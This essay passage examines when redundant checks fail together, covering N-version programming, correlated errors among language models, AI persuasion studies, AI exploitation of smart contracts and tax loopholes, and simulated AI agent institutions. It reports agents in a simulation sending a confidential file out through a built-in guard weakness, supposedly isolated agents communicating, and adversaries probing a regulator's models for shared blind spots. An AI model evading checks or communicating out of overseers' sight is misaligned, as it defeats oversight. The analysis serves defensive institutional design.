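The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and checked the results against a program they trusted. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. Independent programs with the same failure rates would have failed together on about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The observed count was about 100 standard deviations above that estimate.

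The shared mistakes turned up at both universities, so contact between the programmers doesn't explain them. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. To test whether three points lie on a line, some programmers checked for an angle of zero and forgot 180 degrees. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when the researchers asked which parts they found hardest.

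Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and some of his former students objected that stricter working methods would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had never tested their own programs for independence. They also argued that the critics' method made programs more alike, because the programs had to compare intermediate results as they ran and the specification therefore dictated much of the design. Separate agencies that must report in one format, using one approved method, may lose independence in the same way. According to the reply, a later NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

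Diversity still helped a good deal. In the original experiment, the average program failed about 700 cases in a million, while a majority vote of three programs failed about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed only about one. Voting therefore cut failures by a factor of about 17, but left about 40 times as many as a designer who assumed independence would have expected.

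### More guards, less security

The programmers had no reason to rely on one another, but people who know that others are also checking may work less carefully. Scott Sagan (2004) considered this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, when the United States was posting more guards at its nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and argued that extra guards could leave a site less secure.

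Adding guards raises the chance that one of them is a threat. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her. If each guard has a 1% chance of working for the adversary, the chance that at least one does is 4.9% at a site with five guards and 18% at a site with 20.

Guards may also shirk, because each expects a colleague to notice what he misses. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 10% of dangerous licence applications. If a second reviewer joins and each relaxes enough to miss 35%, together they miss 12.25%, even if their errors are independent.

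Managers may also overcompensate for extra guards by taking more risks, which can cancel the benefit. An agency with three reviews instead of one may encourage applications that it used to reject without review. If the reviews together miss 1.07% of dangerous plants instead of 10%, but the agency receives ten times as many applications for dangerous plants, the number it licenses rises slightly.

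Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms (shared causes, shirking and overcompensation). The simulation helps show that Sagan's argument is coherent, but it doesn't measure how often these problems occur at real sites.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

A legislature could try to get independent checks by buying AI systems from several companies. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the missile experiment with AI systems as the programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the screening. In 429 cases per million, at least two of these programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many made the same geometry mistake, using the circle that passes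 through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' tools.

Majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and without it the average program failed about 173 times, so the improvement is less impressive than it looks. Similarly, a vote among advisers can easily overrule one eccentric member, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

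AI systems also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. Some of this agreement probably reflects wrong answers that would tempt people too. But models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

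When Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers, each marker overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them. This weakens the case for using one model to check another's work. An adversary could exploit these shared mistakes by buying access to the models a regulator uses and testing drafts on them in private. If one draft in 100 contains a flaw that all the models miss, the adversary has a 95% chance of finding such a draft within 300 attempts.

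A majority vote may add little when the voters make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a legal benchmark, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it.

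Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. If $n$ forecasters are equally accurate and every pair's errors have correlation $\rho$, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}.$$

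With a correlation of $\rho = 0.77$, averaging three models reduces the variance by only 15%, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it by 23%, the same as averaging 1.3 independent forecasters. A large human crowd with a correlation of 0.2 is equivalent to up to five independent forecasters.

It isn't clear whether better models will make separate checks more likely to fail together. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that they will. But Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that stronger models' programs failed on more distinctive sets of tests than weaker models' programs. The studies used different tasks and measures, and many of the models are now old, so an institution would have to test the models it uses. Separate systems may also find ways to communicate. METR reported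 in August 2026 that AI agents supposedly isolated from one another had done so.

### One persuader, many listeners

The members of a panel may fail together because the same very good persuader influences them all. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

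| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

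The AI's lead seems to come from how much information it can supply. It averaged 294 words a message and replied almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell them apart.

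In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence relative to the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity raised it by 7 pence. By September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on giving was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

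These were private conversations between strangers, and the participants had volunteered for online surveys. Members of a citizens' assembly or a court hear opposing arguments, question witnesses and talk to one another. One sceptical member might expose a false claim to everyone else, or one convert might persuade the others. The experiments can't show which is more likely.

Nor do they show whether an AI that persuades some members of a group would persuade them all. Among participants who at first opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. Suppose each of nine opponents on a board has the same 48% chance of being persuaded, and the proposal needs seven votes. If they react independently, it passes about 7% of the time. If they always react alike, it passes 48% of the time. Requiring seven votes therefore greatly reduces the risk when the AI's success varies from member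 to member, but doesn't reduce it at all if the AI always sways all or none of them.

### Making the checks differ

Little evidence suggests that recruiting members with different backgrounds helps when the problem is a hard question or a strong argument. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as other students. Hackenburg and colleagues found a significant AI advantage in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups they examined. The advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Diverse recruitment should help more against bribes and appeals to self-interest, because a tax cut that tempts a landlord may not appeal to his tenant.

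Using different tools only partly prevents checks from failing together. Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and took majority votes among groups of five programs. When all five came from one model, voting achieved 24% of the improvement it would have if the programs had failed independently. Mixing models raised this to 44%, while varying the instructions made almost no difference. But single-model groups were right more often overall (94% versus 91%), presumably because strong models supplied more of those groups. An institution therefore shouldn't replace a good adviser with a worse one just for variety.

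There is less direct evidence about giving each check its own information. An adversary could fool three agencies with one misleading study if they all relied on it, but would have to corrupt three laboratories if each agency commissioned its own measurements. The laboratories might still use the same flawed method. In an experiment that Knight and Leveson describe, John Kelly and Avizienis had programmers work from three specifications, one in plain English and two in technical notations, and still found 21 related faults. One person had written all three specifications, so this was a weak test of separate sources.

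Staggering the votes has some indirect support, because persuasion fades. If three bodies vote several months apart, an adversary has to persuade each one shortly before its vote or keep up the pressure throughout. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether repeated conversations make the effect last. But staggering also lets the adversary learn from the first body's questions, and later bodies may relax once an earlier one has approved, as Sagan would expect.

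Their speed experiment suggests limiting how much anyone can send. A panel that accepts only ten pages from each side and allows a week to check them would remove much of an AI system's advantage in volume. The limit would also make it harder for honest experts to explain a complicated danger.

Designers can also have a system stop or ask for review when its checks disagree, instead of following the majority. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish railway signals turned red when two programs disagreed. When 15 models answered questions about Colombian law, they all got the same question wrong only 1.6% of the time, so a person who reviewed every disagreement would have had a chance to catch most errors. But an adversary could submit so many cases that cause disagreement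 that the reviewers wouldn't have time to read them properly.

### Measuring independence with planted cases

An institution can test its checks by planting cases with known faults. Staff must not be able to recognise the planted cases, and every check must examine every case, even one that another check has rejected. Otherwise the institution can't measure how often the checks fail together.

Suppose three offices each miss 10% of 1,000 planted applications. If they fail independently, about one application should get past all three, compared with about 11 under the shared cause in the opening example. Five or more would get past all three independent offices only about 0.4% of the time, so if that happens, the offices are very unlikely to be independent.

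Nogueira and colleagues propose *redundancy effectiveness*, the share of the improvement expected under independence that a group actually delivers. By an equivalent measure, the three offices score about 90%, because they cut misses from 10% to 1.07% when independence would have cut them to 0.1%. A reader given only that score could miss that dangerous applications get through almost eleven times as often as the designers expected, so a report should give both figures.

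*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a finer comparison for AI advisers. It asks every model each question five times and counts how often two models give the same wrong answer. It then compares that count with the number expected from the two models' error rates and from how often other models' wrong answers coincide. This helps to distinguish two models that are unusually alike from a question that misleads most models. An institution still needs the raw count, because an adversary looks for questions that mislead every adviser.

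This kind of test can't confirm that a risk is very small. To show with 95% confidence that all three checks miss the same dangerous application less than once in a million, an agency would need about three million planted cases without a single joint miss. A constitutional court that hears 70 cases a year couldn't test nearly that many. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments also can't justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software requires.

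Random test cases can also make the checks look safer than they are. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs' failures overlapped even more on extreme inputs than on ordinary ones. An agency should therefore hire people to design applications meant to fool all three offices, and let them use any AI model that an outsider could buy. If 5% of these applications succeed, a more capable adversary with the same access could probably do better.

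## Whether loopholes are found faster than they are closed

A loophole that gets past every check does no harm if someone repairs it before an adversary finds it. Suppose the adversary would take $1/a$ years on average to find a given loophole, the defenders would take $1/d$ years, and a repair takes $r$ years. If each side is equally likely to succeed at any moment, the chance that the defenders finish the repair first is

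$$\frac{d}{a+d}\,e^{-ar}.$$

| Average search time | Repair takes a week | Repair takes three years |
|---|---|---|
| One year for both sides | 49% | 2.5% |
| A tenth of a year for defenders, one year for the adversary | 89% | 4.5% |
| A tenth of a year for both sides | 41% | Almost 0% |

Finding loopholes ten times faster helps defenders a great deal when repairs take a week, but hardly at all when they take three years. If both sides search faster by the same factor, defenders lose ground, because faster searching doesn't shorten repairs. Schneier's hope that AI will favour defenders in the long run therefore depends on how long repairs take.

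### Rules that run exactly as written

Blockchains provide an unusually public record of how quickly loopholes are found and closed. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and a smart contract is a program on it that holds money and moves it according to fixed rules. Many projects let people who hold a tradable token vote on how to spend the money or change the program.

The DAO was an investment fund of this kind on the Ethereum blockchain. It raised about $150 million in the spring of 2016, and its terms gave the code priority over any description of it in words. On 17 June, someone exploited a flaw in the rule for withdrawing a member's share and took about $50 million. Another rule stopped the attacker from moving the money for about four weeks. Ethereum's developers used that time to write a change to the whole blockchain that would return the money to the members,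 and most users adopted it in July. Those who objected kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic.

Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar, lost its funds through a vote. In April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion for a few seconds, which gave him a two-thirds majority, and passed a proposal that paid him the project's reserves. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. Under its emergency rule, such a majority could carry out a proposal only after it had been public for a day, and the attacker's proposal met that requirement. But the proposal seemed to have no support during the day before the vote, and nothing delayed the payment afterwards.

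Compound, a lending project, had a two-day time lock between a vote and its execution. In July 2024, after two failed attempts, a group of large token holders narrowly won a vote to move tokens worth about $24 million into a vault the group had designed. Opponents called it a takeover, although the group had used its votes as the rules allowed. The time lock delayed the transfer long enough for the group to agree to cancel it, in return for a plan to pay token holders part of the project's income.

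These systems only partly resemble constitutions. Anyone can buy votes in them openly, often anonymously, and no clerk can refuse to carry out an absurd decision. Repair can also be harder than in a state. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 541 real attacks on smart contracts, and only 153 of the contracts were designed to let their owners replace the code. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) adds that such attacks often cause instant, irreversible losses. A government that loses money through a bad statute can repeal the statute and may recover the money in court.

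### AI systems that attack and repair contracts

In a December 2025 project with Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues gave ten AI models 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited since 2020. Together, the models exploited 207 of them on simulated copies of the blockchains. Because some models might have read about the original attacks, the researchers looked separately at contracts attacked after the models' training data ended. Three models exploited 56% of those contracts, for up to $4.6 million in simulated money. The researchers report that such takings had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year, but two contracts accounted for 92% of the value, so the trend rests on very few cases.

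The researchers also ran two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. A volunteer rescued the money at risk from one flaw and returned it to its owners. The researchers couldn't find a way to contact the developer of the other contract, and four days later an attacker used the flaw to take about $1,000.

The costs in this experiment favour defenders. One scan with GPT-5 cost $1.22 on average, but an attacker who didn't know which contracts were flawed would have spent about $1,738 for each flaw found. An owner needs to scan only his own contract, though he has to find all of its flaws and an attacker needs only one.

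EVMbench tests AI agents on 117 serious smart contract flaws from past security audits. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting contracts, compared with 33.3% for a model released about six months earlier. When asked to find flaws, agents sometimes stopped after the first. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* gives the best detection score as 45.6% and GPT-5.3-Codex's repair score as 41.5%. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) objects that at least four of the flaws labelled severe can't be exploited in practice.

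In Huang and colleagues' tests, the best overall system, which used GPT-5.5, scored 37.5% at finding flaws, 43.7% at exploiting them and 23.4% at repairing them. The researchers told the attacking models which function was flawed and how, so the first two scores don't show that exploiting flaws is easier than finding them. The repairing models got the same information plus a record of the real attack and still scored lowest, though on a smaller set of 94 contracts.

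The hard part was stopping the attack without breaking anything else. GPT-5.5's repairs blocked the original attack 47.9% of the time, but fewer than half of those left all ordinary transactions working. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of the attacks but kept ordinary transactions working in only 1.1% of cases. A legislature could likewise close every loophole in a tax relief by abolishing the relief. Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores probably understate what attackers and defenders can now do.

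### Searching the tax code

Tax law is harder to search by machine, because no simulator can show whether a scheme works. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reconstructs 36 known American schemes in a dataset called Shelter Check. Each reconstruction took a tax expert at least nine hours, partly because the public descriptions leave out details needed to carry out the scheme.

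The researchers then changed one step in each scheme so that it would clearly fail, and asked AI models whether it was still legally arguable. An expert would have rejected all 36. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20. A finance ministry using these models would have wasted much of its lawyers' time on schemes that don't work. Yet an older model, o1-preview, produced a scheme that seemed to work and that the researchers believed was new. A tax adviser can tolerate many bad suggestions if one good one saves a client millions. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

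Another approach translates the law into a program and has software search it for loopholes. Erik Hemberg, Una-May O'Reilly and colleagues did this in 2015 and 2016 with a simulation called STEALTH. It contains a population of tax schemes, which are sequences of transactions between partnerships, and a population of audit rules, which give points to suspicious features. In every round, the program keeps and recombines the schemes that save the most tax while attracting little suspicion, and the audit rules that best detect evasion. Once the audit rules could detect one version of a known tax shelter, other versions spread, and the rules then shifted towards detecting those.

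Blair-Stanek and colleagues doubt that such simulations can cover much of the law, because translating even a few sections into formal rules takes so much work. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) finds a loophole with a similar method and suggests that the public could examine every new law this way, but identifies translation as the main bottleneck. Language models could help with this. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), GPT-4o detected an inconsistency in the American tax code with only one of the three prompting methods tested. The study concludes that language models should help write the formal rules and conventional logic software should check them.

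### Parliaments and offices staffed by AI agents

Researchers can also test rules by having AI agents live under them. In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) simulated a small state with 17 agents, including citizens, legislators and a prime minister, over ten legislative sessions that included a budget crisis and a water shortage. They scored power-seeking by scanning the agents' statements and proposals for actions such as banning the opposition from a debate. The score averaged 1.85 under weak rules and free debate. It fell to 0.92 when the agents' instructions included a charter of public-spirited principles, and to 0.45 when an AI mediator also ran the debates.

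However, the index depends on wording, and agents may have learned from the charter to phrase selfish proposals more politely. An adversary that understood the index would phrase its proposals this way. The researchers also ran each version only a few times.

Abdullah X (August 2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, judged agents by their actions instead. The study is the first from a research programme called POLIS and consists of 5,280 simulated episodes. In the main experiment, an agent has to get a confidential file processed. An outside organisation would process it better, but the file can't go there without approval or an authorised clean-up. The table shows four of the six arrangements tested.

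| Arrangement | Episodes that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| No rule stated or enforced | 46 of 384 |
| Detailed written rule, not enforced | 0 of 384 |
| Software guard that checks the file's current permissions | 22 of 384 |
| Software guard that checks the original restriction | 0 of 384 |

All 22 failures of the first guard happened where an ordinary step, such as relabelling the file, could change the file's current permissions. The researcher built in this weakness on purpose, but nobody told the agents to look for it. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, caused 18 of the failures. A licensing office that relies on a certificate the applicant can edit has a similar weakness.

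The two arrangements with no violations worked differently. Under the written rule, no agent tried to send the file out improperly. Under the stronger guard, agents tried in 51 episodes and the guard stopped them every time. In 44 of those episodes, the agent then finished the job legitimately. Only the guard's result gives much reassurance about an adversary, because an adversary has no reason to obey an instruction. Even then, 384 episodes without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of about 1%.

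A test of this kind covers only the attacks that someone thought to include, and designers who write those attacks themselves can easily make their defence look stronger than it is. Ruan and Zhang, for example, plan to test AgentCity's defence against vote-rigging with five agents that submit identical rankings. They acknowledge that this is the easiest case to detect, and that a group which coordinates only on important votes might never be caught. Testing against a single attacker can also be misleading. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of a test for automated network defence, reports that the same defending program scored −136 against the test's standard attacker and −843 against a different one, where scores closer to zero are better.

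Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes testing rules by applying different ones to matched groups of AI agents. He warns that principles from human institutions may not work for AI agents, and results from AI agents may be just as unreliable a guide to a human parliament.

### A decade in Ireland, three months in Washington

Legislatures vary widely in how fast they repair a known loophole. Under the "double Irish", an American company could book profits in a company registered in Ireland but managed from Bermuda, so that neither Ireland nor the United States taxed them at the time. Bloomberg reported in October 2010 that Google had used such an arrangement to save $3.1 billion in three years. Four years later, Ireland announced a repair that closed the loophole to new companies in 2015 but let existing users continue until the end of 2020. By 2017, some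 companies were using a similar arrangement through Malta.

The United States Congress closed a different loophole in three months. Its December 2017 tax law let farmers deduct 20% of their gross sales to cooperatives, which was worth far more than the deduction for sales to anyone else. Private grain companies feared losing their suppliers and lobbied for a change, which Congress passed in March 2018 and made retroactive to 1 January. Even with powerful supporters, the change required a concession to Democrats, who obtained more tax credits for low-income housing as part of the deal.

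A loophole is likely to last when its benefits are concentrated and its costs are spread thinly, as with the tax treatment of carried interest. The cost of the double Irish fell on taxpayers in many countries, while Ireland gained jobs from the companies that used it. The grain companies, by contrast, knew exactly what the loophole in their case would cost them.

An adversary that models a legislature well can predict which loopholes will be hard to close and exploit those. If two loopholes are worth the same to it, it should prefer the one that also benefits several hundred firms in closely contested districts. Those firms will then lobby at their own expense to keep the loophole open, and they may not know that the adversary exists.

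### What legislatures have that software lacks

Defenders have their best chance before a law takes effect, because nobody can yet profit from its loopholes. If they take a tenth of a year on average to find a given loophole, six months of searching will uncover more than 99% of them, compared with 39% if they take a year. But the 2017 tax law went from introduction to signature in seven weeks, enough time to find only about three quarters of its loopholes even at the faster rate. Two of the schemes in Shelter Check exploit flaws in that law. Many blockchain projects hold contests for auditors to find flaws before a contract goes live, yet *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* reports that costly attacks remain common.

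Legislatures can also close a loophole retroactively, which can take away what an adversary has already gained from it as well as prevent further use. In October 1986, Congress created an estate-tax deduction for selling shares to employee ownership plans, but forgot to require that the dead person had owned the shares. That December, an executor, Jerry Carlton, bought shares for $11.2 million, sold them to such a plan two days later at a loss of about $630,000, and claimed a deduction that saved the estate $2.5 million. Congress added the missing condition a year later and backdated it to 1986. The Supreme Court upheld the change in 1994.

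If adversaries expect backdated repairs, a loophole is worth less to them even before anyone closes it. But honest taxpayers then can't fully rely on the law as written, and adversaries have a reason to capture a legislature that can change the law retroactively. Backdating also can't undo every decision. It can recover a tax saving, but it can't reverse the effects of a chemical that a captured regulator allowed onto the market.

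Courts that read a law for its purpose can close a gap without waiting for the legislature, as they do under anti-avoidance standards. But they can be slow. Evelyn Gregory's 1928 tax scheme didn't reach the Supreme Court until 1935. Courts also don't always step in. In 2025, an American judge overturned the fraud conviction of Avraham Eisenberg, who had taken about $110 million from the blockchain exchange Mango Markets. The judge found too little evidence that Eisenberg had made a false statement to Mango Markets, which ran automatically and had no rule against what he did.

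### Testing draft laws in public

The studies so far test AI systems on past schemes, simulated offices and smart contracts. A legislature could learn more by giving a real draft law to two or more independent teams several months before the final vote. The teams would use any AI system that an outsider could buy, and would earn a fee for each loophole that a panel of experienced lawyers accepted. After the drafters repaired the text, the teams would search the new version for loopholes, and the panel would check that the repairs hadn't blocked the uses the law was meant to allow.

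The overlap between two teams' findings gives an estimate of how many loopholes both missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. If one team finds $n_1$ loopholes, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If one team finds 40 loopholes and another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60 (40 × 30 ÷ 20). The teams have found 50 different loopholes between them, so about ten remain. This assumes that the teams search independently. If they use similar AI systems, they will tend to find the same loopholes and miss the same ones, and more will remain than the estimate suggests.

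Publishing a loophole before it is repaired would help people exploit it. The legislature could instead commit to publishing the full list a year after the law takes effect. That deadline would put pressure on members whom the loopholes' beneficiaries had persuaded to delay repairs. Tax officials could then compare the list with the schemes they met over the following years. If most of those schemes were missing from the list, the defenders would need better ways to search. If most were on it and still legal, the legislature would need to make repairs faster.

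## Whether these defences can be turned against the public

A team hired to find the loopholes in a draft law could sell its list to an adversary. Many other defences carry a similar risk, because they let somebody halt a process, keep criteria secret or arrive without warning. An adversary who gains control of that person gains the same power, and some officials will misuse it without outside help.

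### Emergency powers

A state of emergency is an extreme kind of circuit breaker. It suspends some of the ordinary limits on government, and the leader who gains power from it often decides when it starts.

The Roman Republic tried to contain this danger with a time limit. In a crisis, one of the two consuls, who headed the government, named a dictator, who could overrule other officials but had to step down within six months. Romans kept to this limit for about three centuries, and many dictators resigned early. Then Sulla took Rome with his army and became dictator with no time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Their soldiers relied on them for pay and land, so nobody could enforce a time limit on either man.

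Germany's 1919 constitution relied on parliament instead. Under Article 48, the president could suspend basic rights and rule by decree to restore order, but the Reichstag could cancel his measures by majority vote. However, Article 25 let him dissolve the Reichstag. In July 1930, the Reichstag cancelled budget decrees, so President Hindenburg dissolved it and issued similar ones. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. In 1932, Hindenburg issued about sixty emergency decrees while the Reichstag passed five laws. The decree he signed after the Reichstag fire in February 1933 suspended civil liberties and stayed in force until 1945.

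Modern governments also break their emergency rules fairly often. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classed 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful, or about one in seven. The 2024 book version counts three kinds of breach: declaring an emergency unlawfully, breaking the constitution's rules during it, and prolonging it past the legal limit. Breaches were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and in autocracies than in democracies. But *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that during the pandemic, unlawful emergencies were more likely in democracies.

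Stricter rules don't reliably prevent breaches. Bjørnskov and colleagues found that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them. A government that expects a refusal may skip the vote, or the extra requirement may add another rule that it can break. But rules seem to have some effect. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) reports results suggesting that constitutions constrain even governments that took power in a military coup.

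*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Some of that difference is probably due to the crises themselves, which can weaken a democracy even if no one declares an emergency.

### Six hours in Seoul

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on live television. He called his opponents, who controlled the National Assembly, "anti-state" forces. A military proclamation then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control.

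The constitution required the Cabinet to deliberate before the president declared martial law, and required the president to lift it if a majority of all 300 Assembly members demanded this.

The first check failed. Yoon called 11 Cabinet members to his office, and several later testified that he told them his decision without inviting discussion, according to *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026). He called nine others too late or not at all.

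The second check only just worked. Soldiers and police surrounded the Assembly, and some members, including the Speaker, climbed the fence to get in. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, broadcast his climb and asked the public to come and help. Special forces broke in through the windows, and Assembly staff held them back with furniture and fire extinguishers. At about 1 a.m., the 190 members who had reached the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to end martial law. The Cabinet lifted it at about 4:30 a.m.

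Several officers had also failed to do what Yoon wanted, although he had put men from his old high school in charge of the defence ministry and military counterintelligence. One colonel delayed the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes by refusing to let them into restricted airspace. Another told reinforcements not to cross a bridge towards the Assembly. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-geun, testified that Yoon had ordered him to break down the doors and drag members out, but his troops never did.

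The Constitutional Court later said that the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and the soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. But the rule also mattered, because members knew from it where to go and how many of them they needed, and it turned what might have been a protest into a legal command. If soldiers had kept out 40 of the 190 members who voted, the vote would have fallen one short of a majority.

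The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, a week after his party's boycott defeated the first attempt. The Constitutional Court removed him unanimously in April 2025, and Lee won the election in June. In February 2026, a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Prosecutors asked for the death penalty on appeal, and the appeal ruling is due on 26 January 2027, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*. In July 2026, the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for bypassing Cabinet members, falsifying the official proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest.

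A check that can't stop a decision may still make it look proper. Prosecutors accused Han Duck-soo, prime minister under South Korea's President Yoon, of proposing a Cabinet meeting to make Yoon's martial law declaration look lawful. KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports that the Supreme Court found too little proof of that intent, by nine votes to three, and sent the case back to a lower court. The majority thought the meeting was little more than a formality and could not have constrained Yoon, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*. Anews' *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s 15-year prison sentence* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the court called the declaration itself unconstitutional and illegal.

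A plotter who could model officers better would have chosen ones less likely to refuse. Suppose a coup needs five commanders to obey, and each has a 30% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 83%. If the plotter can find five commanders who each have only a 5% chance of refusing, that chance falls to 23%. Forethought warns of the extreme case, in which leaders replace soldiers with loyal AI systems and nobody refuses.

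### Surprise and the rule of law

People also need to foresee how officials will use their powers, which surprise seems to prevent. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that rules must be general, public, clear, consistent, reasonably stable and possible to obey, that they must apply to future conduct, and that officials must enforce them as announced. The Romanian court that annulled the 2024 election, for instance, had no published rule to apply.

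Defenders of random inspection can reply that a published probability is a predictable rule. The manager of the chemical plant knows that he must run the filter every day, what the fine is, and that the chance of an inspection on any given day is 4 in 365. He doesn't know which days the inspector will come, but he would need to know that only if he planned to break the law.

This reply works when chance decides whom officials check, but not when it decides what the law requires. If a computer drew a secret speed limit every morning, even careful drivers couldn't be sure of obeying it. Secret criteria are somewhere in between. A taxpayer who doesn't know the audit formula still knows what he owes, but he can't tell whether officials chose him fairly.

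That uncertainty can hide abuse. In 2013, an inspector general reported that American tax officials had used names such as "Tea Party", a conservative movement, to pick out applications for tax-exempt status. A later report found that they had also used left-wing terms such as "Progressive". The applicants waited months or years without knowing why.

Published odds make favouritism and harassment easier to detect. At those odds, a plant should get about four visits a year, and its chance of getting 12 or more in a year is less than one in a thousand. A critic of the government whose plant gets 12 visits has grounds for a complaint. But an inspectorate with 1,000 plants should expect roughly one such case a year by chance, so a court would also need to see records of the draws. This safeguard assumes that the draws are honest and the inspectorate publishes every visit.

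### Members who never face the voters

Landa and Pevnick (2020) argue in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* that legislators chosen by lot could be easier to capture than elected ones. A representative who wants another term can't favour a rich supporter too openly. A member chosen by lot will leave office whatever she does, so selling her influence may be the best way to profit from the position. The payment needn't look like a bribe, since a trade group could become known for giving well-paid jobs to former members who had helped it.

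Such a reputation would get round two of sortition's main protections, isolation from lobbyists and short terms. The group can build it before the draw, so members would already know what a helpful vote is worth when they are chosen. Secret voting would make it harder for the group to tell whom to reward, but it would also stop the public from finding out which members had sold their votes.

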